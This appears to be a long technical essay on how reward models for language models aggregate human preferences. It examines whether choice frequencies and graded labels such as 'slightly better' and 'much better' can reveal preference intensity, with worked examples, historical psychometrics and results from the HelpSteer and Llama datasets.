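When people disagree, a system can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving them different answers, unless one answer has to serve everybody. A chatbot with access to a user's settings or stored memory may be able to tell which group the user belongs to. In the 70/30 population, it could then give A to the seventy and B to the thirty, which is better than any single answer. Brodkey and colleagues provide an algorithm that achieves the factor L/ℓ for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap.

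Brodkey and colleagues also measured the loss in experiments that were not worst-case constructions. In one, they took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, simulated comparisons from them and trained on one comparison per person. With β = 4, the group that Nash learning served worst would have got 1.27 times as much utility from its own best policy as from the learned one. The whole population was one of the six groups, so its ratio was on average no higher than that, well below the guarantee of 2.07. With error-free choices, for which the theory gives no guarantee, the worst-group ratio was 1.28. In a parallel test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group ratios were 1.32 with β = 4 and 1.36 with error-free choices.

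These losses are mild, partly because of the setting. A KL limit kept every policy fairly close to a uniform choice among the options, and serving the coffees at random gave a worst-group figure of only 1.12. A single policy learned from everyone's comparisons did worse than random serving for the worst-served group. Giving different groups different policies lowered the worst-group figure to 1.08.

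### When the majority's side is also the average's

Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem in another way, by assuming that people differ symmetrically around the average. Each person's utility difference between two answers is the population average t plus a personal deviation e. Symmetry means that for everyone who deviates by +e, someone else deviates by −e. Under this assumption, the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons also has the higher average utility.

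The proof starts at t = 0. Two people with opposite deviations pick the first answer with probabilities σ(e) and σ(−e), which always add up to 1. Every such pair of people splits evenly, so the win rate is exactly 50%. Raising t raises everybody's chance of picking the first answer and lowering it does the reverse, so the win rate is above 50% exactly when t is above 0. (Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry condition for each answer separately, but the proof uses it for the difference between two answers, which is a somewhat stronger requirement.)

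This result leads to the sign estimator. A standard reward model is fitted to the win rates, and when many pairs share the same features, this pulls the estimate away from the average even if the deviations are symmetric. The sign estimator selects the reward function whose order agrees with as many individual picks as possible, regardless of the size of its score gaps. It uses a different loss function in the usual training procedure and doesn't require a record of which annotator made which choice.

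A method based on majorities can recover cardinal information by assuming that utilities are linear in the answers' features. If the available pairs differ in a wide enough variety of ways, knowing which answer in each pair has the higher average utility determines the direction of the average preference vector, and therefore the ratios between the average utility gaps. Only the overall scale remains unknown, and the KL penalty can absorb that. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under linear utilities, the best model for the sum lies in this direction.

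The estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. According to Aouad and colleagues, the best earlier estimators of similar generality converge at a rate of n^(−1/d), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. At that rate, halving the error with twenty features would take about a million times as much data.

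On the same simulated personas, whose preferences were not made symmetric, the sign estimator had a smaller error than the pooled model. The angle between the estimated and the true average preference vector fell from 63° to 41° (0° is perfect, and 90° means no relation). The share of pairs on which the estimate contradicted the average preference fell from 12% to 8%. An error of 41° is still large, and it would reverse 23% of pairs if answers differed equally in all directions of the feature space. The 8% therefore depends on which answers were in the comparison set. These results suggest that the method can still work when preferences depart moderately from symmetry.

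The 70/30 population is asymmetric in a way that makes the sign estimator choose wrongly. Its average difference is −1.1, which favors B, but the estimator follows the 51.2% win rate and picks A. The seventy deviate from the average by +2.1 and the thirty by −4.9, and neither group is balanced by an equal group with the opposite deviation. If the population were split evenly between Δ = 1 and Δ = −3.2, the average would also be −1.1, but A would win only 38.5% of the time and the estimator would rightly choose B. Symmetry forces the average person and the median person onto the same side, so it rules out a mild majority that outvotes a minority with more at stake. The win rate for a single pair can't show whether symmetry holds, because a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.05 would also produce 51.2%, and there A would be the right choice.

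## Do choice frequencies show how strongly a person cares?

The 51.2% win rate in the 70/30 population combines the choices of a hundred people. Suppose a developer instead gives one person the same comparison many times. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, someone in the majority will choose A 73% of the time, and someone in the minority will choose B 99.75% of the time. The developer can then calculate their preference strengths, 1 and 6, from these frequencies.

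### Measuring by mistakes

The idea that inconsistency measures closeness comes from the psychology of perception. In the 1860s Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation from how well people could tell apart stimuli such as two weights. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) quotes an adage from that tradition that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people always or never notice them.

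The psychologist Louis Thurstone applied the method to things with no physical measure, such as the quality of handwriting. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time a person judges it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. The person picks whichever object makes the better impression at that moment. The gap between the two typical impressions is then

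gap = x · √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the two sets of impressions and ρ is the correlation between them. The number x translates the share of choices into standard deviations of a bell curve (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%). If the square root is the same for every pair, the share of choices alone fixes the gap, up to a unit. The Bradley-Terry model is a close relative with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve.

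Equal choice frequencies don't imply equal differences between items when impressions of some items vary more than impressions of others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three specimens, A, B and C, where impressions of each vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of the one before. People would pick B over A and C over B each 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

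### Debreu's condition

Thurstone started from a particular noise curve. The economist Gerard Debreu, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), looked for conditions under which a person's choice frequencies fit some utility scale, whatever the curve. Write P(a, b) for the probability that the person picks a over b, and assume that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. Davidson and Marschak call the central requirement the quadruple condition:

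if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d)

Suppose the gaps on a utility scale match the choice frequencies, so that a larger gap means a more frequent choice. If a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, then u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides shows that u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d), so the person must also choose a over c at least as often as b over d.

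Debreu added two requirements. The options must be plentiful enough that every frequency between two observed ones also occurs, and P(x, z) must depend continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z). Under these conditions there is a function u such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

and the only freedom left in u is the choice of unit and zero. That is cardinal information about one person, obtained without any gambles.

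The result is limited because it assumes that differences in utility are the right thing to compare. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that replacing u with v = e^u and comparing ratios of v instead of differences in u describes exactly the same choices. Three answers with u = 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced, but their values of v are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is 2.7 times the first. Reward models have the same ambiguity. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, write the Bradley-Terry model with v as the utility and the reward as its logarithm. Adding v across people can favor a different answer from adding rewards, and choice frequencies can't determine which to add.

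Baccelli and Mongin also object that Debreu-style conditions mention only choice probabilities, so interpreting a utility gap as intensity requires a further premise that people waver less when they care more. They argue that the theory is meant for people who have no stable preferences or who slip when acting on them, and that it would be strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences. This last claim seems too strong, because an annotator with a firm preference can still slip, and may slip less often when more depends on the choice. Whether annotators behave this way is an empirical question.

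### From a frequency to a gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, solving p = σ(Δ) for the gap gives

Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. With n independent repetitions, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

| Share of choices for the preferred answer | Δ | Repetitions for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16 |
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 20 |
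| 95% | 2.9 | 84 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 404 |
| 99.75% | 6.0 | about 1,600 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | about 4,000 |

Strong preferences take the most comparisons to measure, because all the information about their size comes from rare slips, when a person picks the option they like less. To tell a person who picks their preferred option 99% of the time from one who picks it 99.9% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, a developer needs 628 repetitions of a single comparison (three or more slips mean 99%, fewer mean 99.9%). The same difference in Δ between 50% and 91% takes 13 repetitions. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error of neural reward models that has the same p(1 − p) in the denominator, and conclude that annotators should compare answers that are fairly close in reward.

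Finding out which option has the higher total can take far fewer comparisons than estimating the size of the difference. In the 70/30 population, B has the higher total when the minority's intensity, Δ, exceeds 7/3, which corresponds to picking B 91.2% of the time. If a minority member picks B 33 times in a row, that is enough to reject a rate of 91.2% at the usual 5% level, but it is very little evidence about whether Δ is 4 or 6.

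A person's repeated choices, however, are not independent like coin flips. Davidson and Marschak found in a pilot study that subjects who met the same pair of wagers again nearly always repeated their choice, apparently because they remembered it. Reversing the order of the wagers and inserting other offers in between didn't prevent this. Almost every probability estimated from such repeats would have been 0 or 1, so in the main experiment, where 17 Stanford students made 319 choices each, nobody saw the same pair twice. Annotators would probably remember two paragraphs of text at least as well as a pair of small bets.

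A choice frequency of exactly 1 doesn't show how strongly a person prefers an option. Davidson and Marschak note that if it did, a person who always takes six cents over five, and always takes thousands of dollars over nothing, would have to value the two improvements equally.

### One number for noise and utility

Even a perfectly measured frequency gives only the product βΔ. A person who picks B 99.75% of the time may have Δ = 6 and β = 1, or Δ = 0.6 and β = 10. A careless annotator with β = 1/6 and Δ = 6 picks the preferred answer 73% of the time, and so does a careful one with β = 1 and Δ = 1. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere made this point in 1993 about marketing researchers' models of consumer choice, where the estimated weights on a product's attributes are the true weights multiplied by an unknown scale.

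If one person's β is the same for every comparison, it cancels from the ratios between that person's gaps. A frequency of 73.1% on one pair and 88.1% on another then means the second preference is twice as strong. But β probably varies with the length of the answers, the difficulty of the subject and the time of day. It also varies between people, which is a problem for adding up their rewards.

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the claim that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is a scale effect, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. It uses ten datasets to test models that allow for this effect. Such a model can detect that all of one person's weights are twice as large as another's, but choices alone don't show whether that person cares twice as much or errs less.

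### The curve decides the answer

The 6 also depends on the logistic curve. Keep the observed frequencies of 73.1% for the majority's favourite and 99.75% for the minority's, set the majority's intensity to 1, and change only the assumed curve:

| Noise curve | Minority's intensity | Average difference (A minus B) | P(X over Z), if X over Y and Y over Z are both 73.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line up to certainty | 2.2 | +0.05 | 96.2% |
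| Bell curve, as in Thurstone | 4.6 | −0.67 | 89.1% |
| Logistic, as in Bradley-Terry | 6 | −1.1 | 88.1% |
| Cauchy, which has very heavy tails | 145 | −42.8 | 83.7% |

The same data favour A under the first curve and B under the other three. Debreu's theorem suggests a way to identify the right curve, which the last column illustrates. If two gaps are equal, the gap that spans both is twice as large, and the choice frequency at that double gap traces out the curve. But the bell curve and the logistic differ there by one percentage point, so telling them apart would take thousands of independent choices. The intensities they imply differ most in the far tail, where data are scarcest. Whitfill and Slocum also found that their annotators' stated willingness to pay matched Bradley-Terry gaps poorly.

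### Ponies, bicycles and spelling errors

Baccelli and Mongin retell a harder case that the statistician Leonard Savage put to the psychologist Duncan Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and a plain bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a fancy bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. Offered the two bicycles, he takes the fancy one without hesitation. If leaning slightly towards an option means choosing it 52% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that he will pick the fancy bicycle over the plain one 54% of the time, but he always picks it.

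A strange enough noise curve could fit those three frequencies, but none can fit the boy's choices once a saddled pony is added. He almost always takes the saddled pony over the bare one, but still wavers between the saddled pony and the plain bicycle. He slightly prefers the bare pony to the plain bicycle, so he must prefer the saddled pony to the bicycle by at least as much as he prefers it to the bare pony. He should therefore choose the saddled pony over the bicycle at least as reliably as over the bare pony, yet he chooses it less reliably.

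Choice frequencies mislead here because similar options are easy to compare. The saddle is a small improvement, but nothing else differs, so it decides every choice. Whitfill and Slocum give an equivalent example for language models. In one pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators pick the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance.

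I think this is the most damaging of the objections, because more repetitions don't help at all.

Comparing each answer with a third, very different one helps show how strongly a person cares. Suppose a person picks the correct answer over the third 60% of the time, the misspelt version 59% of the time and the dangerous version 5% of the time. The implied gaps are 0.04 for the spelling error and 3.3 for the danger. Direct comparisons would have put both at 4.6 or more. But this method needs many repeated choices between dissimilar answers, which few datasets contain.

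### One label per pair

Most datasets never repeat a comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in a single comparison, so N answers yield only N/2 labels. Estimating a separate score for every answer would take at least on the order of N·log N labels.

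A reward model gives similar scores to answers with similar features, so it can work around this by using comparisons of other pairs. The fitted score gap between two answers therefore reflects how often annotators, mostly different people, picked the winner in pairs that the network represents similarly. If a fatal dosage error and a harmless wrong digit have similar features, they get similar gaps.

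The result also depends on which pairs the developer collected, even with unlimited data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the ranking that pooled training would produce. Changing how often each option came up for comparison changed the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136.

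### Consistency, agreement and intensity

A figure such as "73% preferred A" can describe how consistently one person chooses or how much many people agree, and neither is the same as intensity. Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, wrote that his law applies ideally to a single observer who judges each pair several hundred times. The usual shortcut is to let subjects "act as random replicates of each other", as the Personality Project's software documentation puts it. This is harmless when people judge how heavy objects are, because their judgments differ little, but it fails when they want different things.

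Two populations can both choose A over B 73% of the time but have average preferences that favor different options. In one, everybody prefers A by 1 and chooses it 73% of the time, so the average difference is +1. In the other, 73% of people prefer A by 5 and always choose it, while 27% prefer B by 20 and always choose it, so the average is 3.65 − 5.4 = −1.75.

How consistently a single person chooses also does not always reflect how strongly they care. An annotator may reject every spelling error but hardly care about spelling. Without medical training, the same annotator may pick at random between a safe dose and a dangerous one, although the difference would matter enormously to them if they understood it.

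### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate gaps between scores. If the scores rank answers correctly, a system that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick the best of them, however distorted the scores are. They use this to justify replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier, and they tested both in more than 12,000 training runs.

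The argument is sound for one person and one prompt, but it fails for the order of summed preferences. Shrinking the minority's intensity from 6 to 0.6 leaves every individual's order unchanged, yet it gives A the higher total instead of B. The order of the totals is enough to pick the better answer, but finding that order requires knowing the sizes of the individual gaps.

### Names on the labels

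Anonymous labels don't show how strongly each person cares. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous noise curve, no amount of anonymous data determines which answer has the higher average utility. They then ask how much it helps to know who gave each label.

Linking two labels from the same person can distinguish populations with the same win rate, as it did for the population whose choices looked like coin flips. If a random member of the 70/30 population answers the same comparison twice, independently, the chance that they pick A both times is 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.0025² = 37%. If everybody preferred A by 0.05, the win rate would also be 51.2%, but the chance of two picks for A would be 0.512² = 26%.

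Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate V, the variance of people's utility differences, and then correct the pooled model with the approximation

win rate ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · V

where Δ̄ is the average difference and σ″ is the curvature of σ. The two labels needn't concern the same comparison, because a model trained on linked labels can predict how one person would answer any two. In a simulation with three groups whose tastes were spread evenly around a centre, the correction moved the trained policy towards the best one.

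The correction does worse on the 70/30 population, where it moves the pooled estimate from +0.05 to +0.09, further from the true −1.1. Choice frequencies level off for strong preferences, so V is estimated at 1.8 when the true variance is 10.3. A variance also can't show that the strong preferences are all on one side. The equation has two other solutions, near −2.0 and +1.9, with no indication of which to use. A third independent answer from each person would in principle reveal the size and choice frequency of each group, if the developer knew that there were exactly two groups.

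With a label from every type of user on every pair, the average becomes recoverable by a surprisingly simple method: keep only the comparisons on which everybody agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's odds of picking A over B are e^Δ, counting Δ as negative for those who prefer B. Multiplying the odds of independent people gives

P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

so the unanimous verdicts depend on exactly the sum that a utilitarian wants. Someone with a mild preference occasionally picks the other side, while someone with a strong one almost never does, and unanimity therefore tends to form around the answer that people care about most.

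Using only unanimous panels wastes a great many labels when people disagree. If seven members of a ten-person panel prefer A by 1 and three prefer B by 6, the sum is 7 − 18 = −11, so a unanimous panel is about 60,000 times as likely to choose B as A. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous, so each usable comparison takes roughly 100,000 labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the language model directly on the labels and is sure to find the best policy given enough data.

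They tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6%. For a language model trained directly on the labels, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the simulation redrew the three users' choices for each pair until they agreed, so it never discarded a pair. Human annotators who remember their answers would probably repeat them, so pairs they disagreed on would have to be discarded.

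The more practical approach, which Shirali and colleagues also recommend, is to train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the scores. This uses every label, including the disagreements, but requires training and storing several models and collecting enough data for each. The reward gaps still come from choice frequencies, so a group that answers carelessly would get smaller gaps, and less weight in the average, than its preferences warrant.

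## What do labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" add?

A developer can ask annotators how much better they find the answer they picked, instead of counting rare slips over hundreds of repeated comparisons. This graded label requires one more decision from the annotator and gives some indication of preference strength even when nobody sees the same pair twice.

### How developers collect grades

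These graded labels descend from the Likert scale, which Lambert traces to the psychologist Rensis Likert's survey work of 1932. Meta used them in 2023 for the language model Llama 2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels had four degrees, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and that Meta's researchers experimented with converting them to the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0. Meta kept the four degrees for Llama 3, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two and discarded every comparison with a lower grade.

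NVIDIA has published its graded data and methods. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. They could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or declare both unusable. They couldn't call the answers equal, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

The guidelines define every grade. "Slightly better" covers minor differences in clarity or formatting and matters of personal preference. "Much better" covers pairs in which only one answer is correct, or only one follows the instructions. In one worked example, an answer is graded "much better" because the other uses capital letters for a list that should have used lower-case ones and gets some biology wrong.

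Such definitions make grades more uniform, but the grades then describe how serious an answer's faults are rather than how much the annotator cares. Someone who cares intensely about a matter of taste has to mark the preferred answer "slightly better". That is sensible if the reward model is supposed to measure quality, but it hides part of the intensity that a utilitarian sum needs. If the thirty people's Δ of 6 came from taste, they would give the same grade as the seventy people whose Δ is 1.

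Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the same scale to 40,476 comparisons, up from 9,125. More than 6,400 annotators took part, including people with science degrees, software engineers and fluent speakers of 13 languages.

### Three losses and one conflict

Let r be the reward of the answer an annotator preferred minus the reward of the other answer, and let m be the grade: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r), ignores m. Three alternatives use it:

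- Margin: −log σ(r − m)
- Weighted: −m · log σ(r)
- Regression: (r − m)²

The margin loss comes from Llama 2 and trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the grade is higher. HelpSteer2-Preference introduced the weighted loss under the name Scaled Bradley-Terry. This loss counts a "much better" label three times. Regression treats the grade as a measurement of the gap.

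Suppose 70% of annotators call A slightly better and 30% call B much better. Fitting a single gap to these labels gives:

| Loss | Lead when "much better" = 3 | Lead when "much better" = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A by 0.85 | A by 0.85 |
| Margin | A by 1.31 | A by 1.35 |
| Weighted | B by 0.25 | A by 0.15 |
| Regression | B by 0.20 | A by 0.10 |

The margin loss uses the grades, but its result still depends mostly on how many annotators prefer each option. Each annotator's influence on the score gap equals the slope of their loss. When A and B have equal scores, that slope is σ(m), which is 0.73 for a grade of 1 and 0.95 for a grade of 3. It ranges from 0.5 at a grade of 0 to a limit of 1. One annotator can therefore have at most twice the influence of another, and a majority of more than two thirds wins whatever the grades are. With grades of 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority,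 any majority above 56.6% wins. Raising the minority's grade from 3 to 30 would only reduce A's lead from 1.31 to 1.29. A's lead is larger than under the plain loss because the margin for the seventy annotators who prefer A also widens the gap.

Under the weighted loss, an annotator's pull at equal scores is m/2, where m is the grade. If thirty of a hundred annotators call B much better (m = 3) and seventy call A slightly better (m = 1), B's total is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and A's is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so B scores higher. But the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of these totals, which can mislead when training trades one prompt off against another. If 90% of annotators call A much better and 10% call B slightly better, the gap is log 27, or about 3.3. If everyone calls A only slightly better, the ratio is infinite and the gap grows without limit, even though the average grade in A's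 favor is 1 instead of 2.6.

Regression gives the average signed grade, 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. If grades measured utility, this would be the utilitarian average itself. (NVIDIA's own regression models apply squared error to ratings of single answers, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, so the gap between two answers reflects the difference between their average ratings.)

The results of both weighting and regression depend on the number assigned to the top grade. If that number is 2 instead of 3, regression gives 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 and A wins. The winner changes at 7/3, the same threshold that the minority's Δ has to pass in the 70/30 population. That Δ is a fact about people, whereas a developer chooses the number for the top grade.

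### What the benchmarks measure

In the HelpSteer2-Preference comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss except regression on the gap. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which one answer is known to be better. The model scored 91.5% with either the plain or the margin loss, and 92.7% with the weighted loss. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7% with the plain loss, 93.0% with the margin loss and 93.7% with the weighted loss. Weighting improved the score by about one percentage point.

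Wang and colleagues used only the weighted loss for HelpSteer3-Preference. Their best models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests on which the best earlier reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. The same base model scored 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on the older HelpSteer2 comparisons, so the new data account for only part of the improvement.

All three benchmarks check only whether the better answer gets the higher score, not how much higher it is. Most items also have a right answer, so they rarely include cases where a majority with a mild preference disagrees with a strongly affected minority.

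*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, has a similar limitation. Its analysis of the HelpSteer3 data found that an annotator's choice alone contains most of the information needed to predict the aggregated preference, and that the grade adds only a modest amount. But the prediction target was which response the majority preferred, so preference strength could add little.

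The survey also found that annotators' written reasons contain 0.89 bits of information about the grade beyond what the pick reveals, which is more than half of the 1.58-bit maximum for a three-way grade. Some of this information may come from reasons that restate the grade, since the sample reasons in NVIDIA's guidelines begin with statements such as "Response 1 is slightly better".

### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

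Ordinal regression learns the boundaries between grades from the data, instead of fixing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in advance. In the version that Afsharrad and colleagues use, the annotator perceives the reward gap s between two answers with some random error. Cut-points divide the range of possible gaps into intervals, one per grade, and the annotator reports the interval that the perceived gap falls in. With logistic noise,

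P(grade) = σ(upper cut-point − s) − σ(lower cut-point − s)

where the upper cut-point of the top grade is infinite. If 0 is the only cut-point, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

If the cut-points are at −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, for example, someone with Δ = 1 says "much better" 12% of the time, compared with 73% for someone with Δ = 4 and 95% for someone with Δ = 6. Telling the last two apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way takes 429 independent picks, but only 27 labels if the developer counts how often each person says "much better". Labels help here because the top cut-point makes the chance of saying "much better" rise steeply around Δ = 3, where the chance of picking the preferred option has nearly levelled off.

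Graded labels can change the result for the 70/30 population. If everybody labels according to these cut-points, and the developer knows them, a pooled model fitted to the graded labels puts B ahead by 0.30, whereas bare picks put A ahead by 0.05. A person who cares six times as much now has about three times the influence, up from 2.15 times with bare picks. B stays ahead until the majority preferring A exceeds 75%, compared with 68.3% for bare picks and 85.7% for the true utilitarian sum.

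In practice, the developer has to learn the cut-points and the rewards together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model fits every label, no scale is best, as with error-free picks, because scaling up the rewards and cut-points together always improves the fit. They solve this by penalising large cut-points, so the unit of the resulting rewards depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

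One study tested three versions of ordinal regression against the margin loss, the weighted loss and soft labels, which turn each grade into a probability such as 95% or 75%. Two HelpSteer datasets, three base models and two benchmarks gave twelve comparisons. The version with symmetric cut-points (the same for preferring the first answer as for preferring the second) had the best average score in seven, and four other methods were best in the remaining five. On RewardBench, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model.

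A more relevant test for intensity is whether the learned gaps predict the grades. On 448 test comparisons with seven levels (the six grades plus a zero for labels that average out), the symmetric version predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The paper's introduction gives about 85% for predictions within one step on held-out data, which doesn't match its test table. Random guessing would be exactly right 14% of the time. A model trained with the weighted loss, with cut-points fitted afterwards, was right only 10.9% of the time. That loss did best in NVIDIA's comparison, but the gaps it produces can be a poor guide to preference strength.

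They also shifted labels by one step at random. Even when they shifted every label, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed above 80%, close to the 84.3% for clean labels. They count this as robustness, which it is, but it also means that accuracy on this kind of benchmark depends little on whether the grades of preference are right.

### A grade as a guess about other people

Liu and colleagues offer a different theory of what a grade means. They convert each label into a number Z between 0 and 1. On a five-level scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. Their one assumption is that

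average of Z = share of the population that prefers the first answer

Training then uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, but splits each label between the two answers in the proportions Z and 1 − Z. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer given that label.

The model for this is Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Individual errors cancel because everyone is estimating the same quantity, which here is the number of people who prefer each option. In the 70/30 population, "A is slightly better" would be roughly the correct label for everyone to give, including the thirty who would be much worse off with A.

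If annotators ignore the instruction and grade their own preferences, a strong preference still counts at most twice as much as a mild one, because the strongest label is 0.5 away from neutral and the weakest preference is 0.25 away. Suppose the seventy say that A is slightly better and the thirty say that B is better, the strongest label on this scale. The average of Z is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.525, which puts A ahead by 0.10.

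Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded and binary labels have the same expected loss for any reward model. With unlimited data, both would therefore lead to the same reward model. Grades help when data is limited, because a label of 0.75 is less noisy than a binary label that is 1 three times out of four. In their experiments, a strong reward model generated the labels in place of human annotators. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. Grading reduces the number of labels needed, but it does not bring the reward any closer to a utilitarian sum.

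### Grades have no fixed spacing

"Much better" means more than "better", but nothing in the words fixes how much more. To see what depends on the spacing, let a_k be the share of annotators who prefer A by at least grade k, and b_k the share who prefer B by at least grade k. Let h_k be the step in value from grade k − 1 to grade k, starting from 0 for no preference. The average value of A over B is then

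h₁(a₁ − b₁) + h₂(a₂ − b₂) + h₃(a₃ − b₃)

For the 70/30 conflict, this comes to 0.4h₁ − 0.3h₂ − 0.3h₃, which favours B if the steps are equal but A if the first step is large enough. The order of the grades guarantees only that the steps are positive, so a verdict holds under every spacing only if all the nonzero differences have the same sign. Since a₁ − b₁ is the majority's lead in votes, such a verdict is never the opposite of the majority's. A developer who lets a minority win because of its grades is therefore always relying on an assumption about spacing.

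The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang pressed a version of this objection against happiness research in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Surveys ask whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers compare the averages of different groups. Fitting cut-points doesn't solve the problem. Suppose happiness x follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation s. Replacing x with e^(cx), for a positive c, keeps everyone in the same order, but the group's average becomes

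e^(cμ + c²s²/2)

If the group with the lower mean has the larger spread, a large enough c reverses the order of the means. If it has the smaller spread, replacing x with −e^(−cx) also reverses the order. Only equal spreads rule out a reversal. For graded comparisons, the logistic curve in the cut-point model has the same role as the bell curve, supplying a spacing that the labels don't contain.

A developer can reply that many spacings are implausible. A wins the 70/30 conflict only if "much better" is worth less than 7/3 times as much as "slightly better". The HelpSteer2 data offer some evidence about this ratio, because the annotators also rated each answer separately from 0 to 4. According to Wang and colleagues, 58% of slight preferences came with a difference of one point in helpfulness, and 93% of strong ones with a difference of three or four. That suggests a ratio of at least 3. But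 the rating points may be unevenly spaced too, and annotators gave the ratings just before the grades, so they may have made the two match.

### Different people, different scales

Some people tend to choose the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, whatever the question. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. If the seventy who prefer A call their Δ of 1 "better" instead of "slightly better", regression gives 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, and A wins although nobody's preference has changed.

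Differences between grades in HelpSteer3-Preference may partly reflect how the annotators were trained. The contractor Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming questions, and their combined grades cluster around "better" in either direction. Another contractor, Translated, supplied the multilingual annotators, whose combined grades cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, but the weighted loss gives firmer grades more influence either way.

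The top grade also hides extremes, because a Δ of 6 and a Δ of 60 both become "much better". If 80% of annotators prefer A with a Δ of 1 and 20% prefer B with a Δ of 6, the true average in Bradley-Terry units is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which favours B. Grading these preferences 1 and 3 gives 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, which favours A. Adding grades at the top would help only if annotators used them sparingly. Annotators who know that higher grades carry more weight have a reason to call every preference "much better" unless a budget limits how often they can.

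### Anchors, personal cut-points and agreement

Giving all annotators the same reference points can reduce differences in how they use the scale. NVIDIA does this with written definitions. Survey researchers also use anchoring vignettes, which are fixed examples that every respondent grades. If one annotator calls a shared pair "much better" and another calls it "slightly better", the developer can set different cut-points for each annotator and use them to correct their other labels.

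The correction is valid only if the shared pair has the same utility gap for both annotators. That is plausible when they are judging how many errors an answer contains. But when the developer wants to measure preference intensity, assuming equal gaps presupposes part of the answer, because the annotator who gives the higher grade may use stronger labels for the same gap or may care more.

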